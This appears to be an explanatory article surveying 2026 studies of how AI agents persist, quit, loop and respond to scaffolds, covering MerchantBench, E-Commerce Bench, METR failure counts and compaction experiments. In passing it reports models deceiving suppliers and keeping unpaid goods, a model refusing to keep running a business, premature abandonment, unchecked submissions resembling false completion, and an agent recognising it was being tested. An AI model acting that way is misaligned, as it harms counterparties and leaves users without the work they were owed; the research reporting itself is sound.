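Fable 5.2 had a different problem. It recognized the test and remembered details from the original paper, such as the fact that each product has a preset sensitivity to price. When a supplier went out of business, it suspected a trap. 新智元 reports that it also placed only small orders, so it never qualified for wholesale prices. An agent can be this cautious and still run the business for the full year.

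Bad conduct can also raise the score. In September, Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 all deceived their suppliers. GPT-6 Sol, for example, kept goods it had not paid for. An equally persistent but more honest model might end the year with less money.

The models don't rank consistently by developer either. When Petersson gave his talk, Opus 4.7 ranked first, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai second, and GPT-5.5 third. A few months later, two GPT-6 models led the table, and the newest Claude models ranked below an older one.

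### An online shop with two decisions a day

MerchantBench, the simulated online shop from July 2026, records when the agent acts, which is necessary for measuring persistence directly. The agent starts with 2,000 yuan in cash and a deposit of 1,000 yuan. It can offer up to 50 products at a time, chosen from 98,843 real products on 1688, a Chinese wholesale site owned by Alibaba. Demand follows a year of actual orders, so sales of products such as electric fans depend on the season.

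The shop holds no stock. When a customer orders something, the simulation buys it from the supplier and has it shipped. Sales bring in money even while the agent does nothing, so neglect is less obvious than with an empty vending machine. Neglect still hurts the shop, because a new listing gains exposure for 14 days and then slowly loses it. By Shi and colleagues' formula, it has lost half of its peak exposure about three months later. Refunds and poor reviews arrive after delivery, so bad products also take time to spot, and an agent has to revisit decisions it made weeks earlier.

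The agent can act in two decision windows each simulated day, or 730 in a year. Each window opens with a summary of the shop. The agent has 26 tools for tasks such as searching the catalog, changing prices and checking on orders. It can use any number of them before it ends the window, within a time limit.

Shi and colleagues tested eight models with two scaffolds and ran every combination three times, for 48 runs. One scaffold, ReAct (short for "reasoning and acting"), is little more than the basic cycle of model and tools. Its standing instructions explain the shop and tell the model to maximize its assets. When the history reaches 160,000 tokens, the scaffold reminds the model to save important information in a notes file, then cuts the history to the latest 30,000 tokens.

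The other scaffold is Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research. It gives the model the same shop, tools and instructions, and adds its own tools for code, planning and memory. The model can also write "skills", procedures it can reuse and revise later. Hermes has the model summarize the history instead of cutting it.

Hermes also comes with its own general instructions, including several about persistence. The model must "keep working until the task is actually complete" and must never end a turn by promising to do something later. These rules suit a request with a clear end, such as building a program, but it is less clear how they apply to running a shop, which is never finished. Other rules, such as those to explore in a targeted and efficient way and not to store task progress in long-term memory, could even work against steady activity.

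### The quietest month

Shi and colleagues measure activity with the Sustained Window Rate, which is the lowest share of active windows in any 30-day period. Each period contains 60 windows, and a window is active if the agent calls at least one of the shop's tools in it.

The table gives the rate for each model, averaged over three runs, along with the final assets in thousands of yuan.

| Model | Rate under ReAct | Rate under Hermes | Change in points | Assets under ReAct | Assets under Hermes |
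|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.4% | 66.1% | −33.3 | 40.9 | 52.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 53.3% | 62.8% | +9.5 | 25.7 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 52.2% | 19.4% | −32.8 | 20.7 | 29.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.0% | 31.7% | −13.3 | 31.9 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6% | 62.2% | +21.6 | 14.5 | 24.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30.6% | 33.3% | +2.7 | 6.6 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 11.1% | 22.2% | +11.1 | 20.7 | 59.5 |
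| Kimi K2.6 | 10.6% | 17.8% | +7.2 | 25.0 | 24.0 |

Sol's 99.4% under ReAct means that it missed one window out of 180 across the quietest months of its three runs. Kimi K2.6 was active in only about six of the 60 windows in its quietest month. A count of tool calls would not have shown this lull. Under ReAct, Kimi made 1,228 calls over the year and Qwen3.7-Plus made 1,221, but Kimi's were spread far less evenly, giving it a Sustained Window Rate of 10.6% compared with Qwen's 52.2%.

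The models kept roughly the same order when the scaffold changed. The rank correlation between the two orders is about 0.69, where 1 means they are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. For these eight models, the squared differences in rank add up to 26, so the standard formula gives 1 − (6 × 26)/(8 × 63), or about 0.69.

Sol and GLM-5.2 came first and second under both scaffolds, and Kimi came last. Most of the disagreement between the two rankings comes from Qwen3.7-Plus, which fell from third place to seventh. Without it, the correlation would be 0.89 instead of 0.69. With only eight models, a correlation of 0.69 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

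Sol and Qwen3.7-Plus each lost about 33 points under Hermes, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 22. Gains and losses across all eight models largely cancelled out, so the average fell only from 43% to 39%. Despite its instructions to keep working, Hermes made some models more active and others less.

The results suggest that an agent's activity depends on both the model and the scaffold. Sol was more active than Kimi under both scaffolds, but it acted in nearly every window only under ReAct.

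Part of the change may come from how the measure works. It counts only use of the shop's own tools, which include the notes file but not Hermes's separate memory tool. An agent that spent a window reviewing its notes could therefore appear active under ReAct and idle under Hermes. The measure also gives checking the account balance the same weight as replacing all the stock. Shi and colleagues don't report how much the rate varied among the three runs of each combination, so some of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

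### Two Qwens and two DeepSeeks

MerchantBench includes two models from DeepSeek and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, which allows a small test of whether models from the same developer persist in similar ways.

The two Qwen models differed widely under ReAct but not under Hermes. In their quietest months under ReAct, Qwen3.7-Plus was active in 52% of windows and Qwen3.7-Max in 11%, while under Hermes the figures were 19% and 22%. The gap between the DeepSeek models instead widened from 10 points under ReAct to 29 under Hermes, because Hermes raised Flash's rate far more than Pro's. Going quiet is not a consistent trait of the Qwen family, since Plus was much more active under ReAct than under Hermes.

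Averaged over both scaffolds, two models from the same developer differ by 21 points, and two from different developers differ by 29. Most of that 8-point gap comes from Sol, whose rate under ReAct is far above every other model's. Without Sol, models from different developers differ by 22 points, about the same as models from the same developer.

This is evidence against a strong trait shared by a developer's models, at least within one generation. The study includes only one generation from each developer, so it can't show whether Sol's steady activity is typical of OpenAI's models.

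### How a shopkeeper goes quiet

The Sustained Window Rate shows that activity dropped, and records of individual runs help explain how. Qwen3.7-Max gradually became less active. Under ReAct, it was active in 68% of windows in the first quarter of the year and 23% in the last. Under Hermes, the share fell from 62% to 37%. Its work in the active windows also changed. Under ReAct, checks for supplier problems rose from 14% of its tool calls to 34%, while it did less to find new products or adjust prices. Shi and colleagues call this shift from improving the shop to responding to problems "Control-Loop Narrowing".

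In one Hermes run, Qwen3.7-Max stopped filling empty places in the shop on day 282 because it misremembered day 285 as the end of the year, though 83 days remained. It noticed the error only when the simulation continued past day 285. Winding down made sense given its false belief, so this was a failure of memory more than a loss of persistence.

Claude Opus 4.8 reduced its workload by shrinking the shop. In one Hermes run, it offered 47 products on day 54 and only three on day 322. It had concluded that removing weak products would send their customers to the rest, but in this simulation each listing has its own demand. Its instructions also stated that empty places reduce the exposure of products. Opus used Hermes's memory heavily, with 261 calls over three runs, and recorded business hypotheses there as "validated" or "rejected". Careful notes can help an agent learn, but here they also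 preserved the mistake for most of the year. The agent was consistently following a bad plan, although the run may look like fading effort from the outside.

The clearest case of giving up was a Hermes run in which Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that the store could not recover. It took no action in the shop in 355 of the remaining 523 decision windows, or about two thirds. Some agents in the AI Village similarly stood by for instructions, but in this simulation nobody was going to send any. Shi and colleagues classify the run as premature abandonment because the agent still had feasible ways to improve the store.

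Even this agent still acted in the other 168 windows. Kimi's activity under Hermes also rose again at the end of the year, to 78% and 74% of windows in the last two months. If these figures are averages over the three runs, the agent that had given up must have acted in at least a third of the windows in the first of those months, because the other two runs can't have exceeded 100%. The published figures don't show what caused this apparent recovery in activity or whether it helped.

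In another run, the same Kimi release handled setbacks well, tracing bad outcomes to the product responsible and replacing it, as Sol did. Qwen3.7-Plus kept a risky product to observe it for longer, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro left its products unchanged after customers demanded refunds. The human players went further than Kimi and searched for a similar product to serve the same customers. These selected examples don't measure how often each player recovered, but they show that Kimi didn't always respond to trouble as it did on day 104.

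### Busy shops and profitable shops

Agents sometimes did better when they were less active. Sol made 4,831 calls to the shop's tools under Hermes, compared with 7,257 under ReAct, and its Sustained Window Rate was a third lower. But it finished with about 52,900 yuan in assets under Hermes, compared with about 40,900 under ReAct. It accepted a lower profit margin and handled more than three times as many orders. Qwen3.7-Plus also acted less under Hermes and earned more.

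Code and written procedures may have let Sol get more out of each action. In its first window under Hermes, it used a short program to set prices for 50 products at once, charging at least 1.7 times the purchase cost. In all three runs, it also wrote itself a procedure for running the shop and revised it repeatedly. Nobody removed these features one at a time, so it's unclear which of them, if any, produced the extra profit.

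Qwen3.7-Max under Hermes earned more than any other combination, about 59,500 yuan, even though it was active in only 22% of the windows in its least active month. Its three runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 55% of the average, compared with only 3% for Sol under ReAct. An owner who wanted consistent earnings might prefer Sol despite its lower average. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, employs most of the researchers behind MerchantBench, though they openly report how often Qwen3.7-Max was inactive.

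Shi and colleagues wrote a simple program that checks the shop every day, removes products that don't sell or have supplier problems, and replaces them with items from the market report. It is active every month, so its Sustained Window Rate is 100%. But it ended the year with 24,500 yuan, and 10 of the 16 combinations of model and scaffold ended with more.

Three people without experience in online retail also had a rate of 100%, and they finished with an average of 217,600 yuan. The best AI combination made 27% of that. The human players made 8,311 tool calls on average, more than any agent, and changed what they sold with the seasons. Sol under ReAct was nearly as busy and almost as regular but made less than a fifth as much money, so steady work wasn't enough to produce the human result, though it may have been necessary.

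Overall, agents that made more tool calls had higher assets. The link between assets and the Sustained Window Rate is weaker, with a rank correlation across the eight models of about 0.60 under ReAct and 0.31 under Hermes. Even the stronger correlation doesn't prove that activity causes profit, because agents that run the shop well may also find more useful things to do.

A scaffold can also improve the result without making the agent more persistent. In the comparison of scaffolds, Hermes raised final assets by 53% on average, while the average Sustained Window Rate fell slightly. Final assets rose for seven of the eight models and fell slightly for Kimi.

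### When three silent turns end the year

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) handles inactive agents differently, by ending the run after three turns in a row without a tool call. A turn is one reply from the model, which may contain a dozen tool calls or none. The agent starts with 100,000 yuan, runs up to four online stores for a year, and bargains with suppliers, about a quarter of whom are fraudulent.

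Under this rule, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's simulation would have ended soon after the model refused to run a dead business, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's would have ended before the model reached the email that led it to start selling again. MerchantBench would have woken either model twice a day until the end of the year. Runs can also end early because of bankruptcy rather than quitting, as happened to 4 of the 18 models in E-Commerce Bench in some of their runs.

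Models also differ widely in how many turns they take. Claude Opus 4.7 finished the year in 432 turns, slightly more than one per simulated day, while Gemini 3.5 Flash took 2,628. Turn counts alone don't measure persistence, because some models handle more text per turn. Kimi K2.6, for example, took 1,017 turns, more than twice as many as Opus, but each of Opus's turns brought in about two and a half times as much text, so the totals were nearly the same. Opus ranked first of all 18 models in both bargaining and avoiding fraud, and its profits were around the middle of the field.

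GPT-5.6 Sol made the most money, ending the year with 1.43 million yuan. It had nearly made the most in MerchantBench too. But it came 16th in avoiding fraud, which again shows that the final balance captures little of an agent's behavior.

Fan and colleagues also looked at whether agents improved with practice. They examined 8,647 repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier. For 16 of the 18 models, they found no clear sign that agents paid less as the year went on.

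## Comparisons with tasks and scaffold held fixed

Early quitting is easier to judge on a question with a known answer, because another model may have solved it with the same tools. When a simulated shop becomes inactive, it is hard to tell how much more the agent could have earned. Several studies from 2026 use questions with known answers and change either the model or the scaffold while keeping the other fixed.

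### An early count of loops and early exits

METR, a research organization that measures what AI agents can do on their own, counted such failures in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025). The researchers read 31 failed runs by GPT-4 1106, a version of GPT-4 from late 2023, and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model, and assigned one main cause to each failure.

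GPT-4 kept repeating failed actions in 12 of its 31 runs, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. However, o1 abandoned the task prematurely in 16 runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4. Poor planning and faulty reasoning, which caused most of the other failures, were about as common in both models. METR's definition of abandonment includes submitting a solution without checking it, so the category includes both quitting and something closer to false completion.

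o1 seems to have looped less and quit more than GPT-4, but too much else differed between them to tell why. o1 solved more tasks, so its failures came from harder ones, and Kwa and colleagues add that the abandonments may be specific to o1. The scaffolds also differed. GPT-4's executed the single command the model proposed, while o1's had the model propose six commands and score each twice, then executed the one with the best average score. This could reduce repetition by itself, because the model has to consider alternatives to a command that has just failed.

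Two other runs from the paper are easier to compare because both models used the basic scaffold. GPT-4 Turbo put a stray backslash in a Python file, tried many times to fix it, and gave up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also failed several times to patch a file, but recovered by rewriting the whole file. Two selected runs can't show how often either model recovers.

### Seven models in one scaffold

Sourati and colleagues removed most of these differences by running seven models in the same scaffold on 1,514 questions about data. The agent has to find out which files, databases, documents or web pages contain the answers. It can run code, query databases and search the web. Its instructions are to compute values from the data and keep working until it has an answer.

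The researchers measured 12 features of each run, including whether the agent used any tool, how often it repeated an identical action, and whether it gave up. They divided the seven models into three groups based on each model's averages for these features. Accuracy in the table is the average over five sets of questions.

| Group | Models | Typical behavior | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators | Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Astra | Use tools in almost every run and rarely give up | 69%, 61%, 70% |
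| Premature answerers | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 | Answer without using any tool on 54% and 24% of tasks | 21%, 21% |
| Early stoppers | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.7-Flash | Give up in about 15% of runs and repeat an identical action in 28 to 29% | 25%, 15% |

Across all seven models, agents answered correctly in 7% of runs where they used no tool and 44% of runs where they used one. The models chose when to use a tool, so tool use may not explain the whole gap. But on the same sets of questions, GPT-5.5 was more than twice as accurate when it used a tool, so it was able to do at least some of the work it skipped.

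The early stoppers gave up only after some effort. By then they had taken a median of 16 actions, compared with 5 in an investigator's run, and had nearly always looked at every kind of source they needed. Most of the tasks they abandoned were possible, since 80% were solved by at least one investigator. However, the investigators had three chances at each task, and a single one of them would have solved fewer. The 80% figure also doesn't show whether giving up was unreasonable given what the agent had found by then.

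These habits depended heavily on the type of question. The two early-stopping models abandoned 445 runs, 427 of them on DataClaw, a set of 492 business questions about messy company tables and policy documents. They abandoned about 43% of their DataClaw runs and less than 1% of their other runs.

GPT-5.5 varied just as much within the same scaffold, from a premature answerer on some questions to close to an investigator on others. It answered without a tool on 89% of the tasks in KramaBench, which asks about collections of irregular files, and on 94% in HybridDeepResearch, which combines a database with web searches. But on DataClaw it made almost exactly as many model calls per task as Opus 5.5 and scored 63%, not far below Opus's 71%.

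### Two reasons for answering too soon

GPT-5.4 fits its group less well than GPT-5.5 does. Sourati and colleagues correctly identified GPT-5.4's group from random samples of its runs only about half the time. Some other clustering methods put it with the investigators or on its own.

GPT-5.4 was also the only one of the seven models that ran without reasoning, because that is its default. With reasoning turned on at medium effort, the share of KramaBench tasks it answered without using a tool fell from 24% to 8%, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 72%. On HybridDeepResearch, the share fell from 32% to 7%, and accuracy rose from 8% to 43%. None of the scaffold changes in the study helped GPT-5.4 as much on these two benchmarks.

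More reasoning barely affected GPT-5.5. At high effort, it still answered without a tool on 78% of KramaBench tasks and 87% of HybridDeepResearch tasks, and its accuracy didn't clearly change. The other model, from the same developer and in the same group, mostly needed a different setting. Comparing the two only at their defaults could easily have led someone to mistake this behavior for a trait of the developer's models.

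### What three scaffold changes did

The first addition was a description of the data for the agent. It covered what each source contained, how to read it and how it related to the others, but included no answers.

In the second, a planner split the question into parts and gave them to several specialist agents, and a verifier accepted their results or sent them back.

The third was compaction, but the scaffold rewrote the agent's memory after every step, not just when the input was nearly full. The results may therefore overstate the harm from ordinary compaction.

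For each addition, the table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points and the cost per task as a multiple of the cost without that addition. Each figure is an average over runs with and without the other two additions.

| Addition | Investigators | Premature answerers | Early stoppers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the data | −0.4 points, 1.9× cost | +3.0 points, 1.4× cost | +4.6 points, 1.1× cost |
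| Several agents | −5.0 points, 1.7× cost | +22.8 points, 4.0× cost | +1.8 points, 2.3× cost |
| Compaction | −2.0 points, 1.2× cost | +0.3 points, 1.4× cost | −1.2 points, 1.8× cost |

The description gave the models that stopped early their largest gain, at little extra cost. On DataClaw, the models that gave up most did so about half as often when they had the description. This makes sense because they usually quit by reporting that no relevant data existed, and the description listed the available data.

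Some investigators relied on the same description instead of looking for themselves. Opus stopped using tools in 73 runs where it had used them before, and started using them in only 11. In the runs where investigators stopped looking, accuracy fell from 68% to 31%. The description was rarely wrong. For example, it might correctly mention a column of prices, and the agent would use that column without opening the table, where it could have noticed a second column with discounted prices.

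Dividing the work helped GPT-5.5 most, raising its accuracy from 21% to 58%. The investigators already looked for evidence, so they had less to gain, and the verifier approved 87% of their wrong answers.

GPT-6 Astra had the opposite problem. Working alone, it correctly answered in four calls whether any metropolitan area had more reports of identity theft than of fraud. In the multi-agent scaffold, the verifier rejected a table labeled "Fraud and Other" as evidence about fraud, and after 41 calls the system reported that it could not determine the answer. It abstained in this way on 15.5% of HybridDeepResearch tasks. The scaffold was designed to make agents more thorough, but it led this investigator to give up about as often as the early stoppers did overall.

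The next table gives each model's accuracy under the basic scaffold and three of the combinations.

| Model | Basic scaffold | Description and compaction | Description and several agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.8% | 65.3% | 61.8% | 63.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.6% | 65.7% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 61.3% | 61.8% | 57.0% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.4% | 23.9% | 57.8% | 56.4% |
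| GPT-5.4 | 21.0% | 31.3% | 40.1% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.6% | 26.0% | 29.2% | 27.7% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 14.9% | 19.9% | 22.1% | 23.0% |

Astra is 48 points ahead of GPT-5.5 under the basic scaffold, but the two are level when all three additions are included. A company that tested them only in an elaborate scaffold would probably conclude that they were about equally good at this work, while one that used a simple scaffold would conclude that GPT-5.5 was very bad at it.

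The benefits of the additions also overlapped. For the premature answerers, the description and the multiple agents together raised accuracy by 27.7 points, less than the 31.7-point sum of their separate gains. Once the planner had made an agent look for evidence, a description of where to look added little.

*ClawsBench* (2026), which tests agents on office work, found a stronger overlap. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the OpenClaw scaffold, either of two additions alone raised the success rate by 58 points, but using both brought almost no further gain, possibly because the remaining tasks were too hard.

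### Making GPT-5.5 look first

GPT-5.5 might have improved with several agents just because they made more model calls, or because it only needed a push to use a tool once. Sourati and colleagues tested both explanations with a single GPT-5.5 agent. In one version, the scaffold rejected any answer until the agent had taken at least one action. In the other, it also rejected answers until the agent had made as many model calls as the group of agents had made on the same task.

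| Questions | Normal | Must act first | Must also use the same number of calls | Several agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KramaBench | 22% | 40% | 38% | 73% |
| HybridDeepResearch | 8% | 22% | 25% | 53% |
| FDABench, multiple choice | 3% | 6% | 6% | 40% |

Neither rule closed more than 37% of the gap. On FDABench's multiple-choice questions, which combine a database with documents and web evidence, they closed only 7 to 8%. The agent typically took one action and then gave the same answer each time the scaffold prompted it to continue. In 50 to 86% of runs, it had already given that answer before looking. On HybridDeepResearch, only 5% of the forced runs used the web, compared with 98% of the multi-agent runs.

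This result is relevant to scaffolds that restart an agent until it has done enough. GPT-5.5 was required to continue, but it did not use the extra calls to investigate, and its answers were not clearly better than when it only had to act once. The planner gave it specific things to find out, and the specialists had to return evidence for them. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the planner and the verifier, so either could account for more of the gain.

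### Compaction and 300 extra checks

With compaction, GPT-5.5 could instead keep working long after it had an answer. When asked which of four stock exchanges had the highest average market value among mining companies, it normally answered after five to seven calls. With compaction, it recorded the same answer by the ninth call and then spent about 300 more actions checking it.

On DataClaw, 42% of GPT-5.5's runs with compaction reached 100 or more model calls, at eight times the cost, while none of its runs without compaction did. Agents that answered prematurely were mostly rechecking results that were still in memory, whereas those that stopped early were mostly fetching information that a rewrite had dropped.

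Compaction reduced the early stoppers' give-up rate by 6 points on the longest third of the tasks, but it lowered their accuracy by 8 points on short tasks, where there was little history to shorten. Part of the benefit for GLM-4.7-Flash may have come from its small context window, since compaction helped it most on tasks where its full history would not have fit.

The task predicted these loops better than the agent's usual behavior did. GPT-5.5 looped in 22% of runs on tasks that needed one to three steps and in 70% of runs on tasks that needed eleven or more. The length of a model's run without compaction predicted fairly well whether the model would loop with compaction, but its habits in that run predicted looping no better than chance.

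A second scaffold change, adding a description of the data, prevented many of the loops. Compaction multiplied GPT-5.5's calls by 9.4 without the description, but only by 1.8 with it. The description stayed outside the memory that the scaffold rewrote, so the agent never lost it. GPT-5.5's looping under compaction therefore also depends on other parts of the scaffold.

### OpenAI's models in two groups

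Under the same basic scaffold, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 often answered without investigating, while GPT-6 Astra investigated like the Claude models. This suggests that persistence is not mainly a trait of a model family. Adding several agents, which helped GPT-5.5, lowered Astra's accuracy.

The groups were more useful for predicting the effect of a scaffold change. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash began with similar accuracy, but dividing the work raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 35 points and Gemini's by less than one. Gemini already used its tools, so making it use them did not solve its problem.

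However, a model's original accuracy predicts the benefit of using several agents about as well as its tendency to answer too soon does. Across 35 combinations of model and question set, the benefit has a rank correlation of −0.65 with original accuracy and 0.60 with the share of questions the model answered without a tool. The comparison between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is better evidence that this tendency matters independently of accuracy, but it involves only two models.

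Models in the same group can also respond differently. With several agents, both Claude models became much less likely to say they were uncertain, while Astra's system became more likely to abstain. The models differ by developer, but only one of the investigators was an OpenAI model, so the difference could equally be specific to Astra.

The evidence for a generation effect is also limited. OpenAI is the only developer with several generations in the study, and GPT-5.4's default setting explains much of its difference from Astra. The two Claude models came out within a week of each other in September 2026, so their similarity is not evidence about earlier or later Claude models. The study includes only one Gemini model and one GLM model.

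Model size and age also complicate the comparison. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an older, cheap model, and GLM-4.7-Flash is small enough for the researchers to run themselves, so their give-ups may have more to do with limited ability than with who made them. Size is a less convincing explanation for GPT-5.5, which has a higher list price per token than Opus 5.5. Outsiders can't check this because the developers don't disclose the sizes of the larger models.

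Finally, the runs were short. Each task allowed at most 300 steps and 600 model calls, and most used far fewer. For models run through their developers' services, a single agent took a median of 4.5 minutes and seven calls per task. An agent that answers a data question too soon may behave differently on a project that lasts a week.

### Swapping the whole program

Other studies from 2026 replace the entire scaffold instead of adding parts to one, and they disagree about how much this changes a model's results. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on questions for AI assistants, with hypotheses fixed in advance. According to *Mingbird* (2026), a later paper on scaffolds, the choice of scaffold changed the same model's score by up to 28 points. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared seven models on coding tasks and found differences ranging from 14 points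 in one direction to 9 in the other, with no scaffold consistently best. It also reports that one of its repeat runs, read alone, would have looked like a scaffold effect.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents chains of coding requests on the same repository. Between 67 and 90% of the chains had the same outcome, pass or fail, when the scaffold changed, and none of the three alternatives to the simplest scaffold raised any model's success rate. But GLM-5.3-Flash broke tests it was supposed to keep passing in 26% of chains under the simplest scaffold and in 36 to 62% under the others. The paper calls this a property of the model. GLM-5.3-Flash does stand out from the other three models, but the scaffold also affects how often it breaks tests, since changing the scaffold can more than double the rate.

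Agents with similar success rates can also fail in very different ways. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source scaffolds on 50 coding tasks. Success rates ranged only from 38 to 50%, but the type of failure often depended on the scaffold. In OpenHands, the agents settled on a plausible but wrong solution in six runs with Qwen and eight with MiniMax. This never happened in Goose or OpenCode. With either model, agents in OpenCode averaged about two turns per task in which they neither changed a file nor ran a new command, roughly ten times as many as in Goose.

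This is the clearest evidence in these studies that a scaffold can make different models fail in similar ways. The evidence on quitting is weaker. Vats and Golev describe Goose as stopping cleanly when stuck, but they base this on a type of failure that occurred nearly as often in OpenCode. The model also mattered in Goose, where MiniMax ran out of turns eight times and Qwen once. OpenCode, unlike the other two scaffolds, had no turn limit, so its runs could not end this way.

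Sometimes a failure belongs to one particular pairing. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, combined four models with four scaffolds and recorded whether each run ended normally with a result that the grader could read. Kimi K2.7 produced the oddest results, on a set of simulated workflows that span several days:

| Scaffold | Runs that ended normally | Average score out of 100 |
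|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 100% | 12.0 |
| Pi CLI | 99.3% | 11.9 |
| OpenCode | 88.0% | 70.4 |
| DeepAgents | 53.3% | 58.7 |

Kimi almost always finished cleanly in the two scaffolds where it scored lowest. Its runs there used relatively few tokens, which suggests it stopped with most of the work undone. Two other models scored between 53 and 63 in those scaffolds, so neither Kimi nor the scaffold alone was enough to cause the problem. MerchantBench showed a milder interaction between model and scaffold, with Hermes making some models more active as shopkeepers and others less active.

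Zhang and colleagues tried to explain the low scores by examining replies in which Kimi's reasoning described a next action but the reply contained no action or text. They found such replies in 40.5% of runs in Pi, 6.8% in Codex, and none in the other two scaffolds. But the affected runs scored less than 1.3 points below the unaffected ones, so the empty replies can't explain the low scores. DeepSeek V4 Flash finished much more consistently. On four other sets of tasks, 91 to 94% of its runs ended normally in every scaffold, though its scores still varied.

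In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested a more specific kind of early stopping. In 175 of their cases, the agent should take no action, but it has to investigate first to establish why. For example, an agent asked to refund a duplicate charge should check whether the charge is a duplicate before declining. It fails if it stops before completing the checks or makes the refund anyway.

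Each model ran in a shared ReAct scaffold and in one associated with its developer. In the shared scaffold, Qwen3.8-Flash succeeded in 67% of these cases, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 in 59% each, DeepSeek V4 Flash in 56%, and GLM-5.2 in 44%. The developer-associated scaffolds raised the success rates of Qwen, GPT and Claude by 5 to 6 points but lowered DeepSeek's by 7 and GLM's by 10.

GLM-5.2 came last in both comparisons, which suggests that the model is the cause. Yet in MerchantBench it was second only to Sol in how regularly it tended its shop. Acting month after month is evidently a different skill from completing an investigation before stopping.

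## Experiments on why agents repeat themselves

Loops are easier to study experimentally than quitting or drifting, because a program can count them without judging the quality of the agent's work. Researchers can delete one entry from an agent's history, or retrain the model, and then count the loops again. GPT-5.5's hundreds of extra checks under compaction suggest that memory is related to repetition, and several experiments test this directly.

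### A definition a program can apply

To apply the strict definition of a loop, the same call with the same result, Chen and colleagues compare each step of a run with all the earlier ones. Let a_t be the tool call at step t and o_t the result it returns. A function κ removes differences in spacing and in the order of the arguments, so that two versions of the same call look identical. Each step then has a signature:

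x_t = (κ(a_t), o_t)

Step t is a looping action if its signature x_t matches the signature x_i of an earlier step i. A run loops if it contains at least one looping action, and the loop rate is the share of runs that loop.

In one of their examples, an agent has to count clusters of online servers on a grid. One tool finds the next unvisited server, and another marks a server as visited. The agent searches from row 3, column 0, and the tool returns the server at that position. After some other work, the agent runs the same search twice more and gets the same server both times, because it has not yet marked that server. The second and third searches are looping actions. The agent marks the server later in the run.

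That agent was Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, working on CodeGym, a benchmark that turns coding problems into tool-use tasks. Most of the paper's experiments use this model on 300 CodeGym tasks, with at most 30 model turns per task. These runs are much shorter than a week of coding, but they are practical to repeat under many conditions.

Chen and colleagues count a single exact repeat as a loop, whereas the coding agent OpenHands flags itself as stuck only after the same action has returned the same result four times in a row. They also tried looser definitions. Near-duplicates, such as a call with slightly changed arguments, made up 47% of Qwen3-8B's actions when it could see its full history, and were more common in successful runs. Small variations are often a sensible way to explore, which is a good reason to count only exact repeats.

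### When the record disappears

Chen and colleagues tested whether agents repeat calls because they have lost track of them. They stopped Qwen3-8B at 300 points in its CodeGym runs, all after a compaction, and made two versions of the history at each point, one with the agent's most recent call and its result and one without them. The model then chose its next action eight times from each version.

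The model repeated the call 3.3% of the time with the record in place and 48.8% of the time without it. Only the record differed, so this is strong evidence that losing it causes immediate repeats.

The model is less likely to make a call when it sees evidence that it has already run it, but evidence that it only planned the call has no such effect. At 150 points where the agent had looped, the researchers added a note that it had proposed the call but not run it. The model then made the call 73.9% of the time, almost exactly as often as before it had first run it. With the full history, including the record of the earlier run, this fell to 16.5%. In a related test, one line stating the call and its result reduced repetition nearly as much as the original entry.

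Compaction removes many such records at once. In these experiments, the scaffold kept the instructions, the task and the six latest messages, and prompted the model to summarize everything in between, including exact values and executed actions. Qwen3-8B's loop rate still rose from 29.0% to 57.3%, and to 64.7% when the scaffold compacted at 2,048 tokens instead of 4,096.

| Model | Loop rate with full history | Loop rate with compaction |
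|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 40.8% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 46.5% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1% | 61.9% |

The Gemini rows include only tasks that ran long enough to trigger compaction, so each Gemini model can be compared with itself but not with the Qwen models. Over all 300 tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 21.3% to 34.3%. The exception is Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which looped often even with its full history, and compaction made no difference.

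The thresholds were also very low, at 4,096 tokens for Qwen and Llama and 1,400 for Gemini. A commercial coding agent usually has room for far more text, so it would lose records less often per step, but it would still lose many over a run of several days.

### Repeating a call that is still in view

Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs when no records were missing, so lost records can't explain all the loops. With compaction, 25.2% of its runs repeated a call that still appeared verbatim in the model's input, and another 32.1% repeated only calls that the scaffold had already summarized. Compaction therefore seems to have added a second source of loops.

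A record that nearly always works can still fail at some point in a run. If an agent had a 3.3% chance of repeating a call at each of 12 steps, about a third of its runs would contain a loop. This is a rough illustration, since the chance varies from step to step. With the full history, 2.3% of actions in the first five steps were repeats, compared with 13.9% in steps 15 to 19. Later steps have more earlier calls to repeat, and only runs that haven't already finished reach them.

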